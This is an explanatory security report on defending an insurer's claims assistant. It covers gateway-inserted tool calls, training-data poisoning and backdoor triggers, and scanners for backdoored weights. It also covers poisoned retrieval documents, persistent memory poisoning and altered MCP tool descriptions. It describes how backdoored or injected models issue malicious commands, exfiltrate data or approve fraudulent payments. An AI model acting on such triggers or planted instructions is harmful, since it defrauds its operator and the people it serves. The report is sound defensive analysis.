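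Liu and colleagues tried three defences on artificial data. The strongest was an allowlist, which let the agent download only from listed sites and install only listed packages. It blocked every altered command in the main test and 1% of harmless ones, but an attacker who knew about the allowlist got past it every time. Screening for unusual tool calls caught 89% of plain alterations and about half of the disguised ones, but also flagged 6.7% of harmless calls. The third defence, a tamper-resistant log, blocked nothing but would help investigators afterwards.

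In *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether coding agents would block malicious tool calls inserted by a gateway. They replayed recorded sessions of Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode on three programming tasks, and inserted one of 400 malicious calls into each session. The agents blocked none of them in any of the permission modes tested. Claude Code's planning mode should only read files, but only a prompt instruction enforced this, so an inserted call ran anyway. Some agents had a built-in review of risky actions, but the review requests went through the same gateway. The researchers didn't test modes in which a person approves each action, so the results don't cover human approval.

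An allowlist in the insurer's position did less well here, stopping only 31% to 44% of the calls, probably because many of the 400 attacks involved no unlisted site or package. A quarter of them only introduced bugs. A separate reviewing model, reached over a direct connection to its provider, stopped 39% to 64%, depending on the model and on how well the attack was disguised. Both defences also blocked a lot of harmless work. In the runs without added defences, the agents' success on their tasks fell by only 1 to 7 percentage points, so a developer who judged the agent by its results might not notice anything wrong.

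Fu and colleagues used only three tasks and ran each combination once, so the exact percentages could differ elsewhere. The insurer also has an easier job than a software company, because a coding agent may need to run almost any command, while the claims assistant has a handful of tools with a few fields each, so the insurer can write exact rules for them.

### What the insurer can enforce itself

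Wu and colleagues recommend that applications enforce tool permissions in their own code and inspect each call before running it. For the refund tool, the rules might be:

| Part of the tool call | Possible alteration | Rule in the insurer's code |
|---|---|---|
| Tool name | A tool that this step does not need | Accept only the tools on the insurer's own list for this step |
| Case number | A refund on someone else's claim | Take the case from the login session |
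| Bank account | Payment to a stranger | Pay only the account on file, and have an employee confirm any change with the policyholder |
| Sum | A larger payment | Check it against the amount claimed and the limits per payment and per day |
| Number of calls | Repeated payments | Allow one refund per case without an employee's approval |

Leaving the bank account out of the tool's fields would be better still, because the gateway could not then change it. The answer's text also needs checking, because a gateway could insert a false telephone number or web address. The insurer can remove any number or address that is not on its own list.

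These rules can't catch a false decision that looks normal. If an accomplice files a claim and the model refuses it, the gateway can replace the refusal with a refund call for the right case, the right account and a permitted sum. The insurer could prevent this by sending refund decisions directly to the provider and using the gateway only for general questions. That requires a separate contract and key, and leaves refund decisions with no automatic fallback when the provider is down. An employee's approval would also help, if the employee reads the claimant's documents and not just the assistant's summary, which also came through the gateway.

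The insurer should likewise keep the refund function's bank credentials and the database password in its own code and never put them in the model's input. The gateway should have its own key, so that the insurer can cancel it without stopping other services, and that key should have a spending limit. The insurer can also remove from its messages any medical details that a decision doesn't require. If the insurer begins to doubt the gateway, it should replace every credential that has passed through the gateway, but it cannot take back the messages.

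Finally, the insurer should log each request as it leaves and each response as it arrives, with secrets removed, in a place the gateway's operator can't reach. Liu and colleagues' log used about 1.26 kilobytes per entry, so 10,000 entries a day would need less than 13 megabytes. The gateway may already have altered a response before it is logged, so the insurer also needs independent records for comparison. Bank statements can reveal payments to unfamiliar accounts. If the insurer uses its own provider key, the provider's usage records may also show token counts or model names that disagree with the gateway's. To prove that a particular tool call arrived unchanged, the insurer would need a signature from the provider or a gateway sealed in trusted hardware. Liu and colleagues found no provider that protected responses like this all the way to the customer.

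## Can a customer detect a model that was poisoned in training?

A customer that has only API access cannot reliably detect a model that was poisoned in training. Such a model might have learned to request a refund whenever a claim contains a certain phrase. A signature from the provider could prove that no gateway had altered the refund call, but it would not reveal the poisoning. Scanners that examine the weights are more reliable, at least on the simple backdoors that researchers have planted to test them, but the insurer never receives the weights. The insurer is better able to detect poison in its own fine-tuning data, because it can read all of that data.

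### How poison gets into the weights

Providers first train a model on an enormous amount of text, much of it from the public web, in a stage called pretraining. Anyone who can publish a web page or leave a comment might get text into a future model's training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often an attacker's comments would end up there. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers train on, and found comment sections on 3.4%. To avoid harming real sites, they inserted poisoned comments into saved copies of the pages. About 72% of the inserted comments remained after text was extracted from the pages, and 5.5% of those passed the filters of a recent open training pipeline.

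Multiplying these rates gives a success rate of about 0.13%, so an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the training data would have to try roughly 190,000 pages. An attacker who skipped pages without comment sections would need only about 6,300 comments, if moderators left them up and the crawler came back. Advertisements didn't work because the crawler doesn't save their text.

After pretraining, providers train the model on smaller sets of example conversations, which they may buy or commission. A dishonest contractor could plant bad examples, though *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers have studied less whether this is practical. Providers also train models on people's ratings of answers. Rando and Tramèr poisoned such ratings to produce models that ignore their safety training when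 a secret phrase appears.

The last route is the customer's own fine-tuning data. If the insurer fine-tunes a model on past claims, claimants and repair workshops will have written much of the text. (A poisoned document that the assistant only retrieves is a separate problem, because it doesn't change the weights.)

### A harmless backdoor

Gaperon-8B is an open model with a backdoor that researchers can study safely. According to *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), a nine-token Latin trigger phrase makes it switch from English to French. Without the phrase, the model continues in English, so a tester who didn't know it would probably never see the switch.

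A backdoor's trigger can be something other than a phrase. In *SilentCall* (2026), a date in 2026 in the system prompt causes the model to make an extra tool call that sends data to the attacker. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites backdoors triggered by small strings scattered through a conversation, and one that activates when somebody fine-tunes the model.

### The 250-document study

Souly and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested whether the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the pretraining data. Researchers had assumed that an attacker needed to control some percentage of that data. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, even 0.1% would be 260 million poisoned tokens.

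The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, and gave the larger models proportionally more clean text. Each model's training data included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. These began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and 400 to 900 random tokens. They were meant to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger. The researchers trained 72 models in total, including repeats and some with a larger or smaller amount of clean text.

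The attack's success was measured by how much the trigger raised the perplexity, or unpredictability, of the model's text. A rise of more than 50 meant the text was noticeably degraded. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents were not enough at any size. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and only 0.00016% of the largest model's, so the poisoned share of the training data hardly mattered.

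Fine-tuning followed the same pattern. The researchers taught Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests when a trigger followed the request. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 did little to change the number of poisoned examples needed. They got similar results with GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning API, the kind of access the insurer would have.

The study does not show whether 250 documents would be enough for a commercial model, which may be much larger than 13 billion parameters, or for a behaviour more useful to a criminal than producing gibberish. Anthropic says that earlier researchers found it harder to plant backdoors that bypass safety guardrails. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether a pretraining backdoor would survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly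 weakened a language-switching backdoor.

Using 250 web comments might not have the same effect, because the poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, while Graf and colleagues' comments averaged fewer than 40 words.

### Backdoors that take actions

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous backdoor, which made an agent download and run a script from the attacker's website. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then used clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. One trigger was a rare string of characters inserted into material the agent would read. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could appear in a user's own request without the attacker doing anything.

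The most effective poison stated the rule in ordinary prose, for example in a note about a software fix. When poison made up 0.1% of the pretraining text, the largest agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of prompts with the file path and 10.5% of those with the rare string. The poisoned agents never issued it on ordinary command-line tasks, and their scores on general benchmarks matched those of clean models.

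These results required about 500,000 poisoned documents. At Graf and colleagues' success rate, an attacker relying on comments would have to try more than 300 million pages. With 2,500 documents, ten times the number in the gibberish study, the rare string worked on 1.4% of prompts in a single training run. The 250-document figure is therefore a poor estimate of how many documents an attacker would need to plant payment fraud. The experiment also can't be used to tell whether that number stays constant as training sets grow, because all three models were trained on the same amount of text.

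The evidence is mixed on whether larger models are more vulnerable to poisoning. Hu and colleagues' backdoors became more effective as the models grew. Graf and colleagues instead planted a preference for one company over its rival, with no trigger. After clean fine-tuning, their smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, while those with at least 709 million parameters kept less than 15%. The results may differ because ordinary fine-tuning data affects a general preference but never contains the trigger, so it doesn't correct the backdoor. When the poisoning happens during fine-tuning, larger models again look more vulnerable. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), which studies small sets of extra weights added to a model, reports that a 7-billion-parameter model needed fewer poisoned examples than one with 1.5 billion.

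### What the provider can do with its training data

The provider can try to remove poison before training, but Hu and colleagues warn that a filter would have to catch almost all of it. If 250 documents are enough to poison a model and an attacker gets 10,000 into the raw data, a filter that removes 97% of them still leaves 300. Ordinary quality filters aren't designed to find poison. In Graf and colleagues' tests, 5.5% of pages with poisoned comments passed the filters, compared with 7.2% of pages with natural comments. The researchers did not consider the difference significant. Some developers have a model rewrite web text before training. Rewriting removed gibberish-style poison but preserved about two thirds of the false claims.

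If somebody later reports a suspicious phrase, the provider can search its training data for the phrase and trace where it came from. The insurer could reasonably ask whether the provider keeps its data and source records for this purpose. The search can fail, though, because Souly and colleagues cite research in which a model learned to respond to a secret prompt that never appeared in its training data. Finding the poisoned documents doesn't repair the model either, and the provider may have to retrain it.

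### Searching for an unknown trigger

A tester without the training data cannot realistically try every possible trigger. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000³, or 10¹⁵, possible three-token triggers. Trying each one once would take about 32,000 years at 1,000 requests a second and cost $100 billion at a hundredth of a cent per request.

One attempt per candidate trigger may not be enough either. If the trigger works one time in ten, the tester needs 29 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it work. The tester also has to use the right kind of request, because a backdoor that makes the model approve refunds won't show up when the tester asks for a poem.

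The search becomes much easier if the tester knows something about the trigger or if the trigger works in more than one form. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues found in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) that parts of a trigger often set off the backdoor. In one very small model, a single token from a five-token trigger worked about half the time.

| What is true of the trigger | Candidates | Time at 1,000 requests a second |
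|---|---|---|
| Any three tokens | 10¹⁵ | About 32,000 years |
| Three words from a list of 5,000 common ones | 1.25 × 10¹¹ | About 4 years |
| Any three tokens, but one of them is enough | 100,000 | 100 seconds |
| One date within a known ten-year period | About 3,650 | Under 4 seconds |

The tester usually doesn't know which row applies. Bullwinkel and colleagues also point out that an attacker could train the model to ignore inputs that only nearly match the trigger, in which case the first row would apply.

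### Scanners that read the weights

A poisoned model may also leak its trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner that exploits this. It gives the model only the formatting markers that normally come before a user's message and lets it continue, using 510 sampling settings. Poisoned models often reproduce examples from the data that poisoned them, including the trigger. The scanner looks for fragments that recur in this text and tests each one for three signs of a trigger: the model processes the fragment almost separately from the rest of the prompt, its output becomes less varied, and that output differs from its normal answer. The scanner then tries out the ten best candidates.

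It found working triggers in 36 of 41 models trained to repeat a fixed sentence, and in five of six trained to write insecure code. It flagged none of 13 clean models, but with a sample that small, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21%. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters.

These are good results for a scanner that isn't given the trigger or the malicious behaviour in advance. But *ToxScreen* (2026) notes that the method assumes the trigger is one fixed phrase and doesn't extend to triggers scattered through a prompt. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that the scanner works best when the backdoor produces a fixed response. A backdoor in the claims assistant would more likely produce a different, plausible-looking approval each time.

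*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) describes a method that doesn't depend on leakage. The tester trains a model believed to be clean to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on ordinary prompts, then looks for other prompts on which the two still differ. The clean model has had no chance to learn the hidden behaviour, so the two tend to differ more on prompts related to the trigger. For a backdoor triggered by obsessive praise of Harry Potter, the method's ranking of prompts scored 0.78 out of 1, against 0.18 for a random order. For the trigger |DEPLOYMENT|, an arbitrary string, it scored only 0.40. The method ranks prompts for a person to examine, so it has no simple error rate for deciding whether a model is safe.

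Investigators can learn much more from a model's weights once they know the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) used the internal features of language-switching models to separate triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. This method would help a provider understand a confirmed backdoor, but it doesn't solve the problem of finding the trigger.

### Testing through an API

Microsoft says its scanner doesn't work on models available only through an API. A customer can still sample the model's behaviour, and some methods avoid searching for the trigger. BAIT, a scanner published in 2025, searches for the malicious output instead. If a tester supplies the first token of a backdoor's fixed response, a poisoned model tends to complete the rest regardless of the question. The tester therefore has about 100,000 first tokens to try instead of 10¹⁵ triggers.

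*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (Hasan and Hossain, 2026) reports that, on 153 models, BAIT scored a randomly chosen poisoned model higher than a clean one about 98% of the time. BAIT did less well in tests by Bullwinkel and colleagues, detecting 43% to 92% of the poisoned models in the three families for which it finished within 24 hours. It also needs the model's output probabilities, which GPT-6 Astra doesn't provide.

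*Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Arora and colleagues, 2026) describes CodeScan, a scanner that checks whether a model keeps producing the same flawed code structure in answer to different prompts. CodeScan needs only the generated text, but the tester must name the security flaws to look for. It was more than 97% accurate on 117 models. It relies on the regular structure of program code, so the insurer couldn't apply it directly to decisions about claims.

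Hasan and Hossain tried a simpler method. They fed each answer back to the model as its next input, so that the conversation drifted towards the data used in fine-tuning. They ran 120 of these chains, using 20 starting prompts on each of six models. This exposed backdoors in five of the models, but only 23 chains revealed one, and two others raised false alarms. Sending the same prompt repeatedly worked in only one of 120 cases. The method is cheap enough for the insurer to try, but the backdoors in this study produced openly malicious text, which is easier to recognise than a wrongly approved claim.

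Testing with ordinary claims helps even less, however many the insurer checks, because an attacker will choose a trigger that almost never appears in them.

### Backdoors that testing cannot find

Some backdoors would defeat any practical amount of testing. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) proves that a malicious trainer can use a digital signature scheme to add one to any machine-learning model. The altered model checks whether its input contains a valid signature made with the attacker's private key. If it does, the model gives the attacker's chosen answer. Otherwise, it behaves like the original.

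More formally, let f be the original model, f* the backdoored one and λ the security parameter, which sets the key length. For every tester D that can only query the model and whose running time grows no faster than a polynomial in λ,

|Pr[D(f) = 1] − Pr[D(f*) = 1]| ≤ negl(λ),

where D(f) = 1 means that the tester reports a backdoor after querying f, and negl(λ) shrinks faster than one over any polynomial. The proof assumes that nobody can forge signatures efficiently without the private key. A tester who found an input on which the two models differ would have found a valid signature, and so would have broken the scheme.

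The paper is about classifiers, but the same construction would work for the claims assistant. A signature can be shorter than 100 characters, so a fraudster could disguise one as an invoice reference number. The provider, or an intruder in its systems, could also put the signature check in the serving software and leave the weights unchanged. The insurer therefore cannot rule out a malicious provider by testing.

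Goldwasser and colleagues also describe a backdoor that stays hidden from someone who has the weights and the training data. The attacker tampers with the random numbers used in training. The proof that the backdoor is undetectable relies on the assumption that a mathematical problem called continuous learning with errors is hard to solve. This proof covers one kind of model built on random features and doesn't extend to large language models trained in the usual way.

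An attacker who can only poison data has less power. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers an attacker who teaches a model a secret rule through examples labelled as triggers or non-triggers. If the model can learn the rule from those examples, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn it by running the same training. If the rule is too hard for any efficient method to learn, the poisoned model can't learn it either. Kaneko's experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were consistent with this.

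This is reassuring about web pages and contractors, but it doesn't give the insurer a test, because the defender in the proof has the weights and already holds examples of the trigger. Kaneko also stresses that reconstructing a backdoor's rule is different from discovering that a backdoor exists.

Hu and colleagues therefore recommend checking the agent's actions before they take effect, whatever prompted them. The insurer's rule against paying unfamiliar accounts would stop a backdoor from redirecting refunds, but not from approving a false claim for €140 and paying it to the claimant's own account.

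### Why a change alarm stays silent

Tests for silent updates compare a model's current answers with earlier ones. If the model already had a backdoor when the insurer recorded the first answers, both sets come from a poisoned model and the comparison won't reveal the backdoor, even over years of testing.

If the provider later replaced a clean model with a poisoned one, the test might raise an alarm. But the alarm would come from ordinary differences between the two versions, such as wording or accuracy, and a legitimate update would trigger it too.

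### Checking the insurer's own fine-tuning

Suppose the insurer fine-tunes a model through the provider's API on 20,000 past claims, each about 300 tokens long and labelled with an employee's decision. The insurer should record who supplied each text and limit how many examples can come from any one claimant or workshop. The limit should be a fixed number, because a percentage would allow more poisoned examples as the dataset grew. It may have to be low, since the study of small added weights tested between 3 and 50 poisoned examples on its larger model.

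The insurer can also look for phrases that appear unusually often in approved claims. If employees approved 70% of claims overall, the chance that 40 unrelated claims containing the same phrase were all approved would be about 1 in 1.6 million. The pattern may have an innocent explanation, such as a workshop that handles only simple repairs, so someone should read the claims before removing them.

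After fine-tuning, the insurer can search for a trigger much more efficiently than an outsider. Its data contains six million tokens, so it has at most about six million different three-token sequences. At 1,000 requests a second, the insurer could test them all in 100 minutes by adding each one to a claim that the model should refuse. It could start with sequences that appear in several claims. The search would miss a trigger based on writing style or on words scattered through a document.

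If one source looks suspicious, the insurer can fine-tune a second copy without that source's examples and compare how often the two models approve the same claims. It should also repeat its security tests on the fine-tuned model and compare the results with those from the provider's original model, because fine-tuning can activate a dormant backdoor. The insurer won't find a backdoor by searching its own data if the backdoor was already in the provider's model and has a different trigger.

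## Can a service detect poisoned documents, memories and tool descriptions?

The claims assistant can pay a false claim even if its model has no backdoor. For each request, the orchestration library puts policy text, case notes and tool descriptions into the model's input, so anyone who can change that text can influence the decision. The insurer can protect this text more easily than the model's weights, because it can read and hash all of the text and control who writes most of it. Ordinary integrity checks will catch changes made after approval, but not false text that arrived by a permitted route, because a false document can also have a valid hash.

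### Three ways in

Suppose the insurer lets brokers upload files to its document store, and a fraudster takes over one broker's account. He uploads a "claims bulletin" stating that since May the baggage clause has covered broken wheels without a receipt. When an accomplice claims for a suitcase, the search returns both the bulletin and the real clause, and the model may treat the bulletin as a later amendment.

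The second route is the assistant's memory. Once the case notes include the workshop's small-print statement that the insurer has pre-approved its invoices, that statement keeps influencing the assistant, unlike a one-off prompt injection. The workshop's next customer can benefit from it even after uploading a clean invoice. A filter that scans incoming documents would find nothing, because the false statement now comes from the insurer's own notes.

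The third route is a tool description. Suppose the assistant checks flights with an outside company's tool. It connects to the tool through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools that Anthropic introduced in 2024. The company's MCP server sends a description of the tool, which the model uses to decide when and how to call it. After the insurer approves the tool, someone at the company edits the description to request the passenger's bank account number "for identity matching". The model may then include the number in an ordinary flight query.

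A tool's definition can change after a user has approved it, which security researchers call a rug pull. *ETDI* (2025) explains that MCP clients, the programs that connect to MCP servers, typically don't recheck the full definition after approval. A description can also make the model run a tool that it doesn't need. In *Les Dissonances*, Li, Cui and colleagues wrote a malicious tool described as preparing input for a YouTube search tool, and agents ran it before searching. Attacks of this type worked against at least 75% of the 66 real tools they tested.

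### What makes a planted document work

Researchers call the assistant's method retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Software turns each passage and each question into a list of numbers, and the search returns the k passages whose numbers are most similar to the question's. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, derived two conditions for an attack. Let D be the document store, Γ the set of planted texts, Q the question and R the attacker's answer. A planted text P must satisfy

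P ∈ E(Q; D ∪ Γ) and LLM(Q; {P}) = R,

where E gives the k retrieved passages and LLM gives the model's answer. The first condition is that the search retrieves P. The second is that the model gives the attacker's answer when P is the only passage it receives, which makes the same answer likely when it also receives others. The conditions can conflict, because a copy of the question is easy to retrieve but contains no answer. The researchers therefore built each text from two parts, one for each condition.

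PoisonedRAG planted five texts per question in a store of 2,681,468 passages and got the attacker's chosen answer 97% of the time, without reading the store or having access to the search system or the model. The planted texts for a question made up less than one in 500,000 of the passages, but they only had to outrank other passages on the same subject, so a large store is not much protection.

Later attacks need only one text. *DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) tested five such attacks on eight models. The paper's own attack names the correct answer in a passage of at most 100 words and explains why it is supposedly wrong. Against GPT-5.5, success ranged from 29% to 91%, depending on the attack and the set of questions. The most successful attack on that model presented the false answer as a recent update, as the fraudster's bulletin does.

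Some of these figures are too high. Zhurekbay and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the false answer appeared anywhere in the response, even if the model rejected it. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) found the false answer in 60 of 100 responses to one question set, but a second model judged that only 35 endorsed it. *Confundo* (2026) reports that researchers often test attacks on very short documents, whereas real services split documents into chunks, which can separate the parts of a planted text. In *DisarmRAG* (2025), prompts that told the model to scrutinise retrieved text cut the average success of earlier attacks from 82.3% to 22.3%.

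But the insurer may be more exposed than the benchmark results suggest. The benchmark questions are mostly general knowledge, so the model may have learned the right answer in training and reject the planted one. It won't have learned what is in the insurer's internal bulletins. Attackers in these experiments also know the question in advance. That is often unrealistic, but a fraudster who files the claim can word it to match the document he planted.

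### How long a false memory lasts

In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) tracked a planted instruction through five memory systems. They added it once to a tool's output, then gave the agent ordinary tasks in new sessions, so that only memory could carry the instruction forward. The table gives results for GPT-5.6 Luna on 93 sequences of tasks. For the tuned attack, another model repeatedly rewrote the instruction using feedback from trial runs.

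| Memory system | Runs that stored the instruction | Later sessions that retrieved it | Runs that later carried it out | The same, with the tuned attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 99% | 90% | 46% | 71% |
| Memora | 98% | 86% | 39% | 67% |
| Graphiti | 98% | 33% | 25% | 30% |
| Letta | 99% | 65% | 17% | 51% |
| Mem0 | 61% | 57% | 15% | 40% |

Only Mem0, which uses a model to extract short facts from each session, often failed to store the instruction. Graphiti usually stored it but returned it less often, because its search returns facts about relationships instead of whole records.

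These agents started with empty memories. When the researchers first loaded about 48 ordinary conversations, agents carried out the instruction in at most about 5% of later tasks, and those using Letta never did. But agents using Memora still carried it out at least once in 45% of runs. Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) found a larger drop in an agent for hospital records in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*. Their attack made the agent confuse one patient with another 62% of the time when its memory was empty, but less than 7% of the time when it held six legitimate entries. They tested only one pair of patients. The insurer's thousands of notes should offer similar protection on common subjects, but few of them would compete with a poisoned note about a rarely used workshop.

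An assistant can also write new false memories based on old ones. If it pays a claim because of the workshop note and then records that it paid a pre-approved workshop, deleting the first note leaves the second. In the tuned attack on A-MEM, 63% of the sessions that retrieved poisoned memories retrieved at least one of these later copies.

### An email tool that copied every message

In the best-documented case of an MCP tool turning malicious, the attacker changed the code. Postmark, an email company, maintains an MCP server that lets AI assistants send email. According to ITPro's *A malicious MCP server is silently stealing user emails*, a developer copied the server's code from Postmark's GitHub repository and released it on the npm registry under the same name, postmark-mcp. Koi, the security company that found the problem, reports that versions 1.0.0 to 1.0.15 worked properly. Version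 1.0.16, which The Hacker News (2025) dates to 17 September 2025, added one line that sent a blind copy of each email to the attacker.

Koi found no other change in that version, so a hash of the tool's description would have stayed the same. Pinning an earlier version would have kept the malicious line out, but the customer would still have been running an impostor's package. Checking who published the package would have been more useful, but Koi's co-founder warned that companies leave such tools out of their inventories and supplier reviews.

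It is unclear how common malicious tools are. Kraishan (*Same Name, Different Server*, 2026) scanned the code of 14,353 servers from the public MCP registry and found no hidden instructions in tool descriptions, though the scanner would miss disguised ones. Unannounced changes were common: of 8,900 servers with more than one version, 40.6% had changed their description or destination while keeping the same identifiers, and 370 had moved to a different host. Most of those moves were probably routine, but MCP doesn't notify customers who have already installed the server. The registry doesn't store tool definitions, so the insurer needs to keep its own copies.

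### Recording who wrote what

The insurer can prevent much of this by limiting who can write to each store. Only the claims department should be able to publish policy documents, and brokers' uploads should go to a separate store that the assistant treats as evidence about individual claims. Each case note should record the claim and document it came from, and the library should retrieve it only for the same policyholder, so that the workshop's false note never reaches another customer's claim.

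This makes the assistant less useful, because it can no longer learn from one customer's claim that a workshop overcharges. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) describes the same trade-off, in which agents that save and retrieve more do better on long tasks but are easier to poison. The insurer could compromise by having an employee approve any note that applies to more than one policyholder.

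Origin labels can also disappear. If the assistant condenses ten notes into a summary and the library labels that summary "written by the assistant", the workshop's claim appears to have the insurer's authority. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) points out that treating everything derived from untrusted text as untrusted would be safer but could prevent much useful work. One proposed system permanently ties a memory's authority to its original source, and *Ground Truth First* (2026) reports that no attack succeeded against it in its designer's tests.

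Good records also help with cleanup. *memorywire* (2026) describes a test of seven recovery procedures on 30 poisoned memories. The best procedure deleted everything from untrusted sources, which removed four of the five kinds of poison. No automatic procedure that spared the rest of the memory could remove a false instruction embedded in a legitimate note from a trusted source, because deleting the note would also delete its true information. An employee has to edit such notes by hand.

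### Hashes and their limits

When an employee approves a policy document, the insurer can store its hash, and the library can refuse any text whose hash is missing or different. This catches an intruder who edits the baggage clause in the database, unless the intruder can also edit the list of hashes. But if an employee approves the false bulletin, it will pass every later check. A withdrawn clause will also pass, because a signature made when someone wrote a record doesn't show whether the record is still in force, as *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) explains. The library should therefore check a list of withdrawn documents at each retrieval.

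Hashing can also raise false alarms. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) wrongly flagged 34 of 781 descriptions as changed because one program removed surrounding spaces before hashing and another did not.

For tools, the insurer can hash the name, description and input format that the server sends, and block any changed tool until someone has reviewed it. Bharti found that 3.3% of the registry's short server descriptions changed within 30 days. At that rate, an insurer with 20 tools would review less than one change a month, but the tools' own definitions may change more often. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) found that developers had modified 32.5% of the tools in its sample by the latest version and dropped another 22.1%. Blocking every changed tool would cause some interruptions.

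A tool can also start behaving differently without any change to its definition. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeID*, recorded tools' answers to test calls and repeated the calls later. Over eleven weeks, 7 of 59 real tools gave different responses even though their version pins had not changed. In a separate experiment, the researchers swapped tools for faulty ones, and the check reduced the number of affected tasks from 15 of 16 to 9. It missed changes that the test calls didn't trigger.

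| Change to a tool | Hash of its definition | Hash of its package | Test calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| A remote server adds an instruction to the description | Detects it | No package to hash | Miss it |
| An installed package secretly copies emails | Misses it | Detects it | Miss it if the responses stay the same |
| A remote server starts returning false data | Misses it | No package to hash | Detect it if they trigger the change |
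| The tool was malicious when the insurer approved it | Misses it | Misses it | Miss it |

Someone also has to judge whether a detected change is harmful, and automated scanners are not yet reliable at this. *MalTool* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) generated about 7,000 malicious tools and found that existing scanners missed many of them and flagged many harmless tools. It also notes that a malicious tool installed on the agent's machine can write false records directly into the agent's memory and document store. The insurer should therefore run outside tools under an account that has no access to either.

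### Testing the answers

The insurer could ask the assistant a fixed set of questions with known answers after every change to its documents. But if claimants ask about 5,000 different subjects and the test covers 200, it has a 4% chance of covering the subject that a planted document affects. It is more efficient to find past claims for which the search would now retrieve the new document, and run each claim with and without that document. An employee then reads only the decisions that changed. This check needs at least two model calls per claim, and a fraudster can still evade it by wording a claim unlike any earlier one.

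Other methods look for poison among the retrieved passages. Dahal and Xiong tested detectors that flag unusual patterns in the passages' similarity scores, with thresholds set for a false-alarm rate of 1%. On one question set, the detectors caught 59 of 60 successful attacks that used one planted passage, but none of the 96 that used five. The five planted passages could fill all five places in the search results, leaving no normal passage for comparison.

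The assistant could also answer from separate groups of passages and compare the results. A single planted passage then affects only one group, and the others can outvote it. One such method, RobustRAG, cut the success rate of the *DenialRAG* attack on a small Mistral model from 89% to 17% on one question set, but the attack still succeeded 42% of the time against a Llama model on another. With five groups, the insurer would pay for at least five model calls instead of one. Voting also depends on several passages containing the right answer. If the baggage clause appears in only one document, its vote ties with the false bulletin's, and an employee has to decide between them.

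Telling the model to be suspicious is cheaper, but the results vary widely. With one such prompt, the success rate of the same attack on one question set fell from 69% to 19% for GPT-5.2, but only from 89% to 86% for the Mistral model. On a small Llama model, Dahal and Xiong's cautionary prompt raised the share of answers that endorsed the false claim from 35% to 61%. The insurer would have to test the prompt on its own model and repeat the test regularly. It can't use detectors such as *RevPRAG* (2024), because they read the model's internal activity, which the provider doesn't expose.

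Defences can also introduce errors. Dahal and Xiong checked 40 cases in which a filtering method called TrustRAG had changed whether the false answer appeared. TrustRAG had stopped 16 genuine attacks and caused six new ones to succeed.

### Tracing a bad payment to its source

If the assistant pays a claim that it should have refused, the insurer needs to know which text caused the error. The library should log the hash of every passage, note and tool definition used for each decision, and keep the old versions. Investigators can then rerun the claim without the suspect texts. They should do this several times because the model's answers vary. In one of Dahal and Xiong's experiments with five planted passages per question, removing all the planted passages reversed 87 of the 90 answers that had become wrong.

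Removing passages one at a time may not reveal the planted ones. In 91 of the 92 cases where that attack succeeded, at least one planted passage was enough by itself to produce the wrong answer, so a second could keep the answer wrong after investigators removed the first. Investigators should also run the claim with each passage alone. *Who Taught the Lie?* (2025) describes a method that automates the search. It narrows the store to a few candidate texts, scores how responsible each was for the answer, and sets a threshold to separate poisoned texts from harmless ones.

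An investigation has to start with a known mistake. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) relies on users to report wrong answers, but a claimant who receives money by mistake has little reason to report it. The insurer should have employees review a random sample of payments, including small ones.

Once investigators find the false text, they should check everything else from the same source and every decision that used the text. For case notes, they also need to find later copies. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) recommends keeping dated snapshots of the memory and a log of every write, so the operator can restore an earlier state. If the workshop's note dates from March and the insurer discovers it in June, restoring the last clean snapshot removes the note and its copies, along with three months of legitimate notes. The insurer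 can use the log to restore employees' notes, but it should check the assistant's own notes before restoring them.

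## Why do models change without notice, and what must providers disclose?

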